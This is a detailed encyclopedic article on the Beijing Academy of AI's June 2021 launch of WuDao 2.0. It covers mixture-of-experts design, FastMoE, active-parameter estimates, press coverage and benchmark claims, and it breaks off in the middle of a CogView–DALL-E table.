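# The BAAI Conference of June 2021 and the launch of WuDao 2.0

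## The conference and what was announced there

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, held its third annual conference from 1 to 3 June 2021. At the opening ceremony it announced WuDao 2.0, a family of AI models whose largest member had 1.75 trillion parameters (the values a model learns in training). BAAI described that model as the largest in the world and ten times the size of GPT-3, a language model from the American lab OpenAI that had drawn wide attention a year earlier. BAAI used the name WuDao (悟道), which means something like "awakening to the Way", for both the family and its largest model, WuDao 1.75T for short.

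### A state-backed institute

BAAI had opened two and a half years earlier, on 14 November 2018, at a technology convention in Beijing. Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*, reported that China's science minister and the mayor of Beijing attended, and that Huang, the head of computer science at Peking University, would run the new institute. The city's science and technology commission and the government of Haidian District founded the institute with support from the national science ministry, according to *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of ChinAI, the newsletter in which the researcher Jeff Ding translates Chinese writing on AI.

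The institute was part of the Zhiyuan Action Plan, a local programme through which Beijing meant to carry out the national AI plan of 2017. Zhiyuan, "source of intelligence", is also BAAI's short name in Chinese. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) lists the institute's backers as including Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the companies Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan-Dianping and Xiaomi.

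One of BAAI's first big projects was to pay scientists. According to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019), it would take on 100 researchers a year until 2021 and give each of them more than 500,000 yuan (about 75,000 US dollars) annually. If all 300 received the money at once, the total would be at least 150 million yuan a year. By January 2020 BAAI had accepted 65, and DigiChina found that only four of them worked in the private sector. Huang said that the scholars could work on anything except subjects on a list BAAI did not publish.

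Ding was unsure what role BAAI played in such work. At the 2019 conference Huang had credited BAAI with releasing the world's largest dataset for object detection, but the paper describing the dataset came from Megvii, and Ding guessed in ChinAI that BAAI's contribution might be funding or "some sort of coordinating power". More than 100 scientists from Peking University, Tsinghua, Renmin University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions worked on WuDao. Their leader, Tang Jie, was a computer science professor at Tsinghua as well as BAAI's academic vice-president.

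In *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, a report from the conference for the technology site PingWest, Du (2021) wrote that BAAI positioned itself as "the OpenAI of China" and that its senior people could hardly talk for five minutes without mentioning the American lab. Both institutions did basic research and trained very large models, whose size brought attention that helped them attract staff and business partners. The main difference Du saw was that private funders paid for OpenAI, while BAAI relied heavily on the science ministry and the city of Beijing.

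### Why size was the measure

The equation of a straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters, a and b. Fitting the line to data means finding good values for them. A neural network, the kind of program behind WuDao and GPT-3, is a far longer calculation with millions or billions of parameters. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values and adjusts them, example after example, until the network's output comes closer to the right answer. With more parameters, a network can capture more of the patterns in its data, but it needs more computing. In *US-China tech war*, published in the South China Morning Post, Feng gave the rule of thumb of the time that, in general, the more parameters a model has, the more sophisticated it is.

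The other idea behind the launch was pre-training. For most of the 2010s, developers built a separate model for each job. Huang explained the drawbacks in an interview for the October 2021 Science and Technology Daily article *同一模型完成多场景任务 人工智能大模型或加速技术落地*. These small models need hand-labelled examples, seldom work outside the setting they were built for, and have to be tuned by specialists, whom smaller firms can't afford. A pre-trained model starts instead from a huge body of unlabelled material. With text, the usual exercise is to predict missing or following words, so the text itself supplies the answers. Developers can then adapt the model to many tasks with a little extra data, or sometimes none. The article compares pre-training to a general undergraduate education and the later adaptation to graduate school. Chinese writers mostly said "large model" (大模型) where English speakers said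 "pre-trained model".

GPT-3 did the most to link the two ideas. OpenAI released it in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times the 1.5 billion of its predecessor, GPT-2. The basic design had changed little, so it was natural to attribute the improvement to scale. In January 2021 Google followed with the Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion parameters but was a mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the model processes any one piece of text. In April the Chinese company Huawei announced PanGu-Alpha, a Chinese-language model that had 207 billion parameters according to AI Business' *Chinese AI academics claim to have created the world's largest language model* (2021).

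### From the first WuDao model to the second version

BAAI released its first model, Wen Hui, in January 2021, and on 20 March it presented four models together as WuDao 1.0. *China's GPT-3?* (Hecate He, 2021), an article on the AI news site Synced, describes them. Wen Yuan was a Chinese and English language model with 2.6 billion parameters. Wen Lan, with 1 billion, related images to text. Wen Hui, which by then had 11.3 billion, was the most ambitious because Tang's team wanted to use it to study reasoning and other "cognitive" abilities. It could also write classical Chinese poems on modern subjects. The fourth model, Wen Su, dealt with proteins and other biological molecules.

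The largest WuDao model in March had 11.3 billion parameters, and the largest on 1 June, ten weeks later, had about 155 times as many. Du attributed the speed largely to China's supercomputers, which BAAI had access to partly because some of its core members had worked on the national supercomputing projects. BAAI's researchers had also written FastMoE, their own software for training mixture-of-experts models.

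Besides WuDao 1.75T, the announcement of 1 June covered expanded versions of the smaller models and a new sub-model, CogView, which produced pictures from written descriptions. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* gives 198 billion parameters for one model in the Wen Yuan line and 650 million image-text training pairs for Wen Lan, which had used 50 million in March.

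### Three days in June

Accounts differ on the launch date. Feng wrote that BAAI unveiled the model "on Monday", which would be 31 May, but the evidence for Tuesday, 1 June, is much stronger. Du's report went online that afternoon and describes the demonstrations as taking place the same day. Hua (2021), in *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布*, a Science and Technology Daily dispatch datelined Beijing, 1 June, gives the same date. Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) reports an announcement on Tuesday at a three-day forum running through Thursday. The following year's conference did open on 31 May (Beijing Foreign Affairs Office, *2022 BAAI Conference Kicks Off*, 2022), which may have helped the wrong date persist.

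The conference had grown since its first edition in autumn 2019, which drew 1,500 participants and more than 100 leading experts from China and abroad, according to ChinAI. In 2021 BAAI invited over 200 speakers and held 29 forums, on site and online. One forum was devoted to pre-trained models. Others covered the mathematical foundations of AI, chips, drug discovery, start-ups, women in AI, and ethics.

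Three guests gave keynote talks at the opening. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, spoke about "System 2", the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. Zhu Min, an economist who headed Tsinghua's National Institute of Financial Research, spoke about data as an asset. E Weinan, a mathematician at Peking University, spoke about the relation between AI and science.

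### What BAAI's leaders said

BAAI's central claim at the ceremony was that WuDao 2.0 was the world's largest model and the first in China to exceed a trillion parameters. BAAI said it had 1.75 trillion, 150 billion more than the Switch Transformer.

Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's chairman, explained the reason for building such a large model. Zhang had helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and had later run the software company Kingsoft. "The way to artificial general intelligence is big models and big computer," Du quotes him as saying. (Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that could do every kind of intellectual work, as people do.) Hua's dispatch gives a more cautious Chinese version, in which large models plus large computing power are, for now, "a feasible path" to it.

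Zhang then compared the large model to a power plant. It takes in data as fuel and produces a general capability that many kinds of applications can use. Connecting those applications to the model would give society what Zhang called a *zhiwang* (智网), an "intelligence grid" that works like the electricity grid. Zhang described the large model as strategic infrastructure because other products would run on it.

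The analogy contains an economic argument, based on the problems with small models that Huang described. A factory doesn't build its own generator if it can buy electricity. Similarly, a firm without AI engineers could use a model that someone else had trained at great expense, and the expense would be worthwhile because thousands of users shared it. This works only if the large model is general enough that each application doesn't need its own labelled data and specialists.

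Huang made a similar point with a pun. He said AI was moving from *da lian moxing* (大炼模型), everybody smelting models, to *lian da moxing* (炼大模型), smelting large models. The first phrase recalls the late-1950s campaign in which Chinese villages made steel in backyard furnaces. Science and Technology Daily extended the comparison, saying that households smelting steel for their own use do not fit the way modern industry develops. At the conference Huang also gave a commercial reason for building large models, saying that however many models there are, "it's the biggest, best performing few that eventually get commercialized".

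But Huang did not think large models would be enough for general intelligence. WuDao was to be BAAI's model for information. The institute was also working on Tiandao, a model for physics, and Tianyan, one for the life sciences, and hoped to eventually fuse all three.

Tang said that WuDao should combine data with knowledge to produce "cognitive intelligence" and let machines think like humans. Global Times reported that he hoped WuDao would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to be taken for a person in written conversation, but Hua's report uses the Chinese phrase 超越图灵测试, which means to go beyond the test. Tang described the new version as "big and smart" and said that his team now had its own complete chain, from pre-training theory to software to the evaluation of finished models. He showed a list of benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, on which BAAI reported better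 results than earlier systems, including some from OpenAI and Google.

### Poems, pictures and a virtual student

In the demonstrations, Du saw WuDao write poems and couplets in traditional Chinese styles, compose essays, answer questions, describe images in words and create fairly realistic images from descriptions. Feng also mentions recipes. BAAI emphasized this mixture of text and images because most deep learning models of the time did only one kind of task. However, the demonstrations presented WuDao as a family of models, and sub-models produced at least some of the results. CogView provided the image generation that BAAI compared with OpenAI's DALL-E, and Wen Su made the protein predictions.

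The most widely reported announcement was Hua Zhibing, whom BAAI introduced as China's first virtual student. She was a digital character who looked like a young woman, and she debuted in a video that presented music, a poem and paintings as her work. BAAI had developed her with Zhipu AI, a start-up that Tang and his team had created to find uses for WuDao, and Xiaoice, a chatbot company that had split off from Microsoft. Tsinghua's computer science department formally enrolled her on the day of the launch, with Tang as her teacher.

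Tang told Chinese media that Hua Zhibing, unlike other virtual characters, already had some capacity for reasoning and emotional interaction. AI Business reported him as saying that if she began at the level of a six-year-old in 2021, she would reach that of a twelve-year-old within a year. Peng Shuang, a co-founder of Xiaoice, spoke more modestly of enriching campus life and cooperating on creative work. In Sixth Tone's *China's Newest Computer Science Student Is a Computer*, a Tsinghua computer science major called her a product whose functions several parties had built separately and then merged, and "not really a milestone".

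### Plans for use

BAAI wanted companies to build on WuDao, and by Feng's count it already had 22 partners, including the phone maker Xiaomi, the delivery service Meituan and the short-video company Kuaishou. Alibaba's research arm, Damo Academy, was working with BAAI on using CogView to design clothes to a shopper's wishes. BAAI was also in talks with the search engine Sogou and with Xinhua, the state news agency. Tsinghua University mentions paperwork, video captions and press releases as possible uses.

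Researchers and businesses could apply to use the model for free. BAAI planned to build more demonstration applications with its partners during the rest of 2021. In 2022 it intended to combine its programming interfaces, which let outside software send requests to a model, into a single platform that might eventually earn money. OpenAI had already done the same with GPT-3.

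## How the model was built and what 1.75 trillion counts

WuDao 1.75T had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it probably used fewer than 10 billion of them on any one word, while GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its own. Like Google's Switch Transformer, WuDao 1.75T was a mixture of experts (MoE), which stores many versions of the same component and runs only one or a few of them at a time. BAAI's comparison with GPT-3 counted the parameters each model stored, although WuDao 1.75T did much less computing per word.

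### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Both models are transformers, the standard design for language models since the late 2010s. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, so that "bank" can mean something different next to "river". The feed-forward part then works on each token separately, multiplying its list of numbers by two large tables of parameters in turn. In a typical transformer, the feed-forward part holds about two-thirds of a layer's parameters.

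An MoE model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with a pool of them. These are the "experts", though nobody assigns them subjects, and whatever division of labour they have emerges in training. He, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *FastMoE*, set out the usual procedure for a token:

1. A small additional network, the gate, computes a score for every expert.
2. The gate selects the *k* experts with the highest scores. In the models of 2021, *k* was usually one or two.
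3. Those experts process the token, and the others do nothing.
4. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its score and adds up the results.

The layer's output is the sum of g_i(x) · E_i(x) over the selected experts, where x is the token's list of numbers, E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is that expert's score. For example, if a layer has four experts with scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.25, and *k* is two, the layer's output is 0.6 times the second expert's output plus 0.25 times the fourth's.

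The gate can learn because the output is multiplied by the score, which lets the training procedure calculate whether a higher score would have helped. If the score only decided which experts ran, a small change in it would usually leave the output unchanged, and there would be no basis for adjusting it.

With *k* fixed, a developer can add experts almost without limit, and the computing per token hardly changes. But the system must keep every expert in some machine's memory and send each token to the machines that hold its experts.

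### What FastMoE added

In early 2021 the only system able to train MoE models at this scale belonged to Google and depended on Google's own software and chips, called TPUs. Jiaao He and colleagues at Tsinghua, BAAI and the start-up Recurrent AI wrote FastMoE as an open alternative. It ran on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) and on PyTorch, the programming framework that most AI researchers already knew. Someone training a language model with Megatron-LM, a widely used package, could convert the model to MoE with two lines of code.

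FastMoE spreads the experts over many machines, so the number of experts can grow with the number of GPUs. Each machine has a copy of the gate but its own set of experts. Once the gate has assigned tokens to experts, the machines exchange counts of the tokens they will send, set aside memory for them, and then send them.

FastMoE also collects all the tokens bound for the same expert, processes them together and then restores their original order. This is faster because GPUs multiply large tables of numbers more efficiently than small ones. A simple program that handled tokens one at a time reached less than 5% of a GPU's peak speed. Jiaao He, FastMoE's main developer, told the search company Zeta Alpha (2021) that grouping tokens gave a speedup of up to 47 times.

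Tang called FastMoE a cornerstone of WuDao 2.0 in the same interview, but the tests in the FastMoE paper were small. In the scaling test, total speed rose from 10 trillion operations per second on two GPUs to 25 trillion on eight. Two GPUs together ran at only half the speed of one because they spent so much time communicating. The team also trained a GPT-style model with 96 experts per layer, which did better than an ordinary model using the same amount of computing. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), a paper on a competing system, noted seven months after the launch that large-scale training results for FastMoE were still not available.

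Sources also conflict on whether FastMoE supported load balancing. Without it, a gate tends to favour a few experts, which become overloaded while the rest learn little. According to a launch text on the developer site SegmentFault, the new generation of FastMoE supported the balancing methods of two Google models, the Switch Transformer and the earlier GShard. Six weeks later Tang told Zeta Alpha that FastMoE still lacked load balancing and that his team was working on it. Perhaps the public version lagged behind the one BAAI used. If the gate in WuDao 1.75T sent little data to many of its experts, part of the 1.75 trillion parameters contributed very little.

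### From 4.8 billion parameters to 1.75 trillion

The clearest description of the model's structure came in 2022, a year after the launch, when Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), to which Tang belonged, published an introduction to its next large model. The group wrote in passing that the team had built WuDao 1.75T by extending a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters with 480 experts.

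Multiplying 4.8 billion by 480 gives about 2.3 trillion, which is too many. The team must have multiplied only part of the model, as one would expect, since the experts in an MoE model normally share the attention parts. This is enough for an estimate of the active parameters, the ones that process a given token. The estimate assumes that the team replaced every feed-forward network with 480 experts of the same size. Let F be the feed-forward part of the original model and R everything else, both in billions:

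F + R = 4.8

480F + R = 1,750

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 479F = 1,745.2, so F is about 3.64 and R about 1.16. If the gate picks one expert in each layer, the active parameters are R + F, or 4.8 billion, the same as the original dense model. If it picks two, they are R + 2F, or about 8.4 billion. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 36 times the first figure and 21 times the second.

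The assumption may not be exactly right. It puts 76% of the original model in the feed-forward part, somewhat more than the usual two-thirds, so the experts may have been larger than the networks they replaced. That would make little difference, because even if the experts held every one of the 1,750 billion parameters, each of the 480 sets would have at most 3.65 billion.

None of the makers' accounts gives the number of experts that WuDao 1.75T used per token, but two is a reasonable guess. A caption in the launch text on SegmentFault describes a gate that picks two, though it explains how FastMoE works in general. The speed tests in the FastMoE paper also used two. However, the Switch Transformer, whose method the new FastMoE was supposed to support, used one.

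### The supercomputer and the 100-trillion-parameter test

FastMoE was meant for ordinary hardware, but the team trained its largest model on a Sunway supercomputer. Tang confirmed this to Craig Smith, host of the podcast Eye on AI, in a conversation transcribed in Thompson's *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022). Tang said that models of 10 billion or 100 billion parameters ran on normal machines. Some of the WuDao code was not published because it worked only on the supercomputer. Outsiders who downloaded FastMoE therefore got the general method but lacked some of the code needed to repeat the largest run.

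Tang also told Smith that in June the team had trained a model with 100 trillion parameters. He added, "It's not convergent." A model has converged when further training improves it little. The team stopped well before that point because it only wanted to prove that it could run a model of that size. Tang's remark was about this larger model, not WuDao 1.75T, which had less than a fiftieth as many parameters. He did not say how long the team had trained WuDao 1.75T.

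A paper on a system called BaGuaLu makes the 100-trillion test more plausible. Ma and Zhai, with colleagues at Tsinghua, used the entire new-generation Sunway machine. They report that BaGuaLu could train models of 14.5 trillion parameters at more than a billion billion operations per second, and that it had "the capability" to train models of 174 trillion. Tang's figure falls between the two. These results show that a supercomputer could hold and update that many parameters, but not whether a model of that size would have learned anything useful.

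### What the model trained on

WuDao's training data came to 4.9 terabytes. Tang broke this down into 1.5 terabytes of Chinese text, 1.4 of English text and 2 of images, and stressed that the text figures were for what remained after cleaning. Press reports at the launch had given 1.2 terabytes for each language, which would leave 2.5 for images.

On the same day, BAAI announced WuDaoCorpora 2.0, a data collection that is easy to confuse with the 4.9 terabytes Tang's team used for training but is about 19 times as large. It contained 3 terabytes of Chinese text, 90 terabytes of combined text and images, and 181 gigabytes of dialogue. BAAI built it while developing WuDao and presented it as a resource for the whole industry.

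The model was trained with GLM (General Language Model), a method Tang's group had developed. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next token. BERT, an earlier Google model, learned by filling in hidden words, which made it better at analysing text than at writing it. GLM hides whole stretches of text and has the model rebuild them one token at a time. Tang hoped this would let one model both analyse and write text.

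The images' role in WuDao 1.75T is less clear. Connor Leahy, an open-source AI researcher who joined the podcast, asked Tang how WuDao handled images as input and output. Tang replied that the team combined Chinese, English and images, then described CogView, the separate sub-model for making pictures.

More importantly, the makers' accounts do not give the number of training tokens for WuDao 1.75T, the usual measure of how much data a model processed in training. Dataset size does not show this, because a model may train on only part of a dataset or go through it several times. The token count matters even more in an MoE model, because each expert learns only from the tokens that the gate sends to it. With 480 experts, two experts per token and perfect balance, each expert would receive 1 token in 240.

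### What the extra parameters were worth

Tang, one of WuDao's developers, told Zeta Alpha in July 2021 that the additional parameters of an MoE model did not guarantee better performance. Jiaao He, another developer, told an interviewer that the general ability of MoE models was still unclear. By 2022 Tsinghua KEG was more definite, writing that MoE models perform worse than dense models of the same scale.

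The second comparison is between an MoE model and a dense model that needs the same amount of computing. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison. The team, at Meta AI, trained a series of dense models and a series of MoE models on the same English text, each for 300 billion tokens. The MoE models had 512 experts in every second layer and used two per token. The team tested both series on six multiple-choice tasks in reading and common sense, without worked examples. Each row of the table pairs an MoE model with the dense model that took roughly the same computing to train.

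| MoE model (total parameters) | Average accuracy | Dense model with similar computing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 62.4% | 125 million | 53.6% |
| 52 billion | 68.2% | 355 million | 60.4% |
| 207 billion | 70.7% | 1.3 billion | 66.8% |
| 1.1 trillion | 75.0% | 6.7 billion | 72.2% |

The MoE model scored higher every time, but its lead shrank from almost nine points to less than three. The largest MoE model also narrowly beat a dense model with 13 billion parameters, which scored 74.2%. It had six times as many parameters as GPT-3 but did not beat the 76.9% average that OpenAI had reported for that model. However, GPT-3 had taken about 19 times as much computing to train.

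The advantage was smaller when the models received worked examples before each question. On the three tasks tested this way, the 1.1-trillion-parameter model averaged 70.1%, between the dense models with 6.7 billion parameters (69.3%) and 13 billion (71.8%). The study's results suggest that a trillion-parameter MoE model is about as good as a dense model roughly a hundred times smaller. People sometimes summarise the difference as "hundreds of times", which slightly understates the MoE model's performance.

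Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on one task, gave worse results. Artetxe and colleagues did not fine-tune their largest model, but their 207-billion-parameter MoE model fell from 70.5% to 42.2% on a test of common-sense sentence completion after fine-tuning, while a dense model of 2.7 billion parameters rose from 65.9% to 90.0%. This raises doubts about the plan BAAI presented at the conference, under which many companies would adapt one large model to their own needs. However, the team fine-tuned the MoE models the same way as the dense ones, and acknowledged that other methods might work better for MoE models.

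Nobody ran such an experiment on WuDao 1.75T, but the largest model in the Meta study had a similar design. It had 512 experts, compared with WuDao's 480, and its dense counterpart had 6.7 billion parameters, compared with 4.8 billion for WuDao's. If the two designs behaved alike, WuDao 1.75T would have performed about as well as a dense model of perhaps 10 billion parameters. The comparison is loose because the languages and data differed and the length of WuDao's training is unknown, but it is still a better guide to performance than the total parameter count.

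### The dense successor

In December 2021 Tang's group at Tsinghua decided that its next large model, GLM-130B, would be dense. GPT-3 was closed to most people and, as the group saw it, supported only English. The group wanted a model that was accurate in both Chinese and English and that anyone could download and run on a single server. It chose 130 billion parameters because a model of that size would just fit on a server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs.

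The project had trouble finding a sponsor because, according to Tsinghua KEG, no organisation wanted to pay for such a large model and then give it away. A first attempt in January 2022 ran into hardware failures, unstable training and software bugs, and the group found that training a model of 100 billion parameters was very different from training one of 10 billion. In the spring it adapted its code to four kinds of hardware, including Sunway. Then Zhipu AI, a start-up from Tang's team, provided 96 servers with eight A100s each. Training began on 6 May 2022, and by 3 July the model had processed 400 billion tokens, half of them Chinese and half English.

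GLM-130B had less than a thirteenth of the parameters of WuDao 1.75T, but it used all of them on every token, so by the estimate above it did 15 to 27 times as much computing per token. Tsinghua KEG reported that the model scored 44.8% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test in English, slightly ahead of GPT-3. It also predicted the last word of a passage correctly 80.2% of the time, against 76.2% for GPT-3. *GLM-130B* (2022) covers 112 language tasks and includes an appendix of lessons from the project's failures and successes.

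The group still planned to build a new mixture-of-experts model with trillions of parameters. It planned to use GLM-130B as the base, much as it had used the 4.8-billion-parameter model for WuDao. GLM-130B was 27 times as large as that earlier base.

### The return of mixture of experts

The field as a whole did return to the design. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the same Tsinghua circle as FastMoE and the first BaGuaLu, describes MoE as the standard way to build very large language models. Newer models typically have hundreds of small experts in a layer and use eight of them per token, while earlier ones used one or two. Developers have largely solved the chronic load imbalance of the early systems, but occasional spikes remain. Zhai and colleagues observed them in about 3% of training steps, and a spike can crash a run by filling a GPU's memory.

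Two later Chinese models also reached the trillion-parameter scale. Moonshot AI, a company founded by Zhilin Yang, who co-wrote the FastMoE paper, released Kimi K2 in 2025. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a model for scientific work, in February 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026).

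| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters per token | Experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | dense |
| WuDao 1.75T (2021) | 1,750 billion | about 4.8 or 8.4 billion (estimate) | 1 or 2 of 480 (assumed) |
| GLM-130B (2022) | 130 billion | 130 billion | dense |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1,040 billion | 32.6 billion | 8 of 384 |
| Intern-S1-Pro (2026) | about 1,000 billion | about 22 billion | 8 of 512 |

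Kimi K2 has about 40% fewer total parameters than WuDao 1.75T but uses roughly four to seven times as many on each token.

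## How the launch was reported, and which claims held up

Early reports of the launch repeated BAAI's parameter count, and most compared it with GPT-3's. Some mentioned the mixture-of-experts design, but none of those explained what it meant for the count. A reader could easily have concluded that WuDao was ten times as powerful as GPT-3.

### Chinese and Hong Kong coverage

China's state media presented the launch mainly as a national achievement. In Science and Technology Daily, Hua repeated BAAI's claims to a national and a world record, and wrote that FastMoE was the key to breaking a foreign technical bottleneck. The bottleneck claim had some basis, since the only earlier system of the kind depended on Google's own chips. Hua called FastMoE an "MoE system" and named two of the balancing methods it supported, but didn't explain the abbreviation. Global Times also wrote of foreign bottlenecks,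 described FastMoE only as a deep learning system, and called the launch a signal of China's ambition to lead the world in AI.

Du, writing for PingWest, was more careful, and warned that "numbers don't tell a full story" before comparing WuDao with GPT-3 and the Switch Transformer. Du named mixture of experts, explained how FastMoE differed from Google's system, and presented the benchmark results as BAAI's claims about its sub-models, but didn't say how few of its parameters a mixture-of-experts model uses at once.

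Hong Kong's South China Morning Post covered the launch under the heading "US-China tech war". Feng's report called WuDao 2.0 the world's "most sophisticated" language-processing model, although BAAI's claim was about size. The two claims were linked by the rule of thumb that models with more parameters are more sophisticated. The report also gave the Switch Transformer 1.6 billion parameters instead of 1.6 trillion, which would make WuDao more than a thousand times as large. The summary above the article had the right number and said the United States kept an edge because it dominated semiconductors.

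### Western coverage

Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* described WuDao as "seemingly capable of doing everything GPT-3 can do, and more". The article closely resembles Du's and even repeats Zhang's oddly worded phrase "big models and big computer", so Engadget probably worked from Du's article or from the same BAAI material. Du had mentioned sub-models, but Engadget described a single model that composed poems, drew pictures and predicted the structures of proteins. It likened FastMoE to Google's mixture of experts, and the only difference it discussed was the hardware.

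Two other sites then relied on Engadget. Engadget had written that GPT-3 could produce text "indiscernible from human-crafted prose", but VentureBeat used the same words about WuDao 2.0.

VentureBeat gave the fullest Western account of the design. It traced mixture of experts to the 1990s and mentioned the gating network. However, it described the experts as models specialised in different tasks, which wrongly suggests that developers assign each expert a task. It too left out that the model uses only some of its parameters for each input.

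Much of the VentureBeat article was about "AI nationalism". It listed American research proposals, including a Senate bill worth more than $110 billion over five years, and reported that Beijing had given BAAI 340 million yuan ($53.3 million) in 2018 and 2019. VentureBeat concluded that WuDao 2.0 highlighted the work needed before the United States could "close the AI gap with other world superpowers". A parameter count is weak evidence for that conclusion, and VentureBeat cited no test in which WuDao 1.75T had beaten an American model.

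The Next Web's *China's 'Wu Dao' AI is 10X bigger than GPT-3* (2021) was the most sceptical of the three, though its headline also said that the AI could sing. It said that size wasn't everything, that few details of the training were available and that a direct comparison with GPT-3 was impossible. It also expressed doubt that "brute-force" growth would lead to general intelligence. It didn't mention the model's use of mixture of experts, which would have been a more specific reason for doubt.

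### "Model diffusion"

VentureBeat also described WuDao 2.0 as the latest example of what Jack Clark called "model diffusion", meaning that many state and private actors were now developing models like GPT-3. Clark's remarks were about HyperCLOVA, a 204-billion-parameter Korean model from Naver, not WuDao. They appeared in issue 251 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, dated 31 May, the day before the launch (Clark, 2021). VentureBeat also identified him as OpenAI's policy director, although he had left in December 2020 and announced in the same issue that he had co-founded Anthropic.

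Clark's examples included Huawei's PanGu, smaller models in Russia and France, and an open-source effort by EleutherAI. He argued that generative models reflect and magnify their training data, so nations care how these models represent their cultures. A machine translation of Naver's press release used the term "AI sovereignty".

WuDao, with its large stock of Chinese text, fits this reading well. The reading requires only that China have several groups able to build large models, not that WuDao be better than GPT-3. Even for HyperCLOVA, Clark wanted more technical details before deciding whether it was comparable to GPT-3.

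### Largest among what?

Reports disagreed about which record WuDao held. Global Times called it the largest pre-trained deep learning model, while Tsinghua University called it the largest natural-language model. BAAI's claim is sound if it means that WuDao had more total parameters than any other pre-trained model announced by that date, but not if it means active parameters.

The record lasted about four months, until Alibaba's M6-10T, a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters. Jeff Ding, of the ChinAI newsletter, and Xiao date that model to 8 October 2021 in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), their review of 26 Chinese models for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

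Their list also casts doubt on the claim that WuDao was China's first trillion-parameter model. It dates M6-T, a one-trillion-parameter model also from Alibaba, to 31 May 2021, one day before BAAI's announcement. BAAI could still claim to be the first to go well beyond a trillion. The two projects also overlapped, because the WuDao 2.0 release included an earlier M6 model that Alibaba had built with Tsinghua.

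Tsinghua University made a similar comparison for a smaller model in the family, writing that a Wen Yuan model with 198 billion parameters needed only 320 GPUs to run, while the slightly smaller GPT-3 used 10,000. But the 198-billion-parameter version was also a mixture of experts, as Ding and Xiao note, so much of the apparent saving in GPUs may come from that design.

### The nine benchmarks

BAAI's claim to have outperformed OpenAI and Google rested on nine benchmark results. Analytics India Magazine's *Wu Dao 2.0*, whose headline called the model China's answer to GPT-3, "Only Better", lists each result with the rival system. The last column of the table shows which part of the WuDao family probably produced each result. Only the CogView entry is certain, and the others are inferred from the purpose of each sub-model or method.

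| Benchmark | Task | Rival | Probable source in WuDao |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | Label photographs without task-specific training | OpenAI's CLIP | Wen Lan |
| UC Merced Land-Use, zero-shot | Label aerial images | OpenAI's CLIP | Wen Lan |
| MS COCO, English retrieval | Match photographs with captions | Google's ALIGN, OpenAI's CLIP | Wen Lan |
| MS COCO, multilingual retrieval | The same in several languages | UC2, M3P | Wen Lan |
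| Multi30K, multilingual retrieval | The same in several languages | UC2, M3P | Wen Lan |
| MS COCO, image generation | Draw a picture from a caption | OpenAI's DALL-E | CogView |
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word of a passage | Microsoft's Turing-NLG | A 10-billion-parameter GLM model |
| LAMA | Recall facts | AutoPrompt | P-tuning |
| SuperGLUE, few-shot | Understand language after a few examples | OpenAI's GPT-3 | P-tuning |

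Six of the nine tests involve images, although much of the press described WuDao as a language model. The Switch Transformer isn't among the models used for comparison. GPT-3 appears once, and that result probably came from P-tuning, a method for adapting a model to a task with little data. None of the nine comparisons clearly involved WuDao 1.75T.

On the LAMBADA benchmark, BAAI could truthfully claim a win over Microsoft's Turing-NLG, but not over GPT-3. The 10-billion-parameter GLM model scored 72.35% in its developers' tests, ahead of the 67.98% they listed for the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. GPT-3 scored 76.2%. When GLM could read the passage only from left to right, its score fell to 67.18%, slightly below Turing-NLG's.

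### CogView against DALL-E

The best-documented comparison is the one between CogView and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator of January 2021. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *CogView*, describe a model with 4 billion parameters, roughly a third as many as DALL-E. The work involved two stages of training:

1. The team trained an image tokenizer, which compresses a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens. Each token is one of 8,192 possible codes. A decoder can turn the grid back into a slightly blurred picture.
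2. The team then trained a transformer on 30 million pairs of Chinese text and images. It reads the words first and learns to predict the image tokens one by one, much as GPT-3 predicts text.

To make a new picture, the transformer takes a description and produces 1,024 image tokens, which the decoder converts into pixels. At first, an ordinary transformer of this size failed within 1,000 training steps because some of its internal numbers grew too large for the 16-bit format the GPUs used to store them. The team found two simple ways to keep the numbers in range and presented them as useful for training other large models.

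For the comparison with DALL-E, the team used captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and scored the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and FID measures how far the average and spread of those lists differ between generated pictures and real photographs. Lower scores are better. Following OpenAI's procedure, the team also recalculated the score after blurring both sets of pictures by increasing amounts, which removes fine texture and leaves mostly the larger shapes and colours.

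| Blur radius | CogView FID | DALL-E FID |
|---|---|---|
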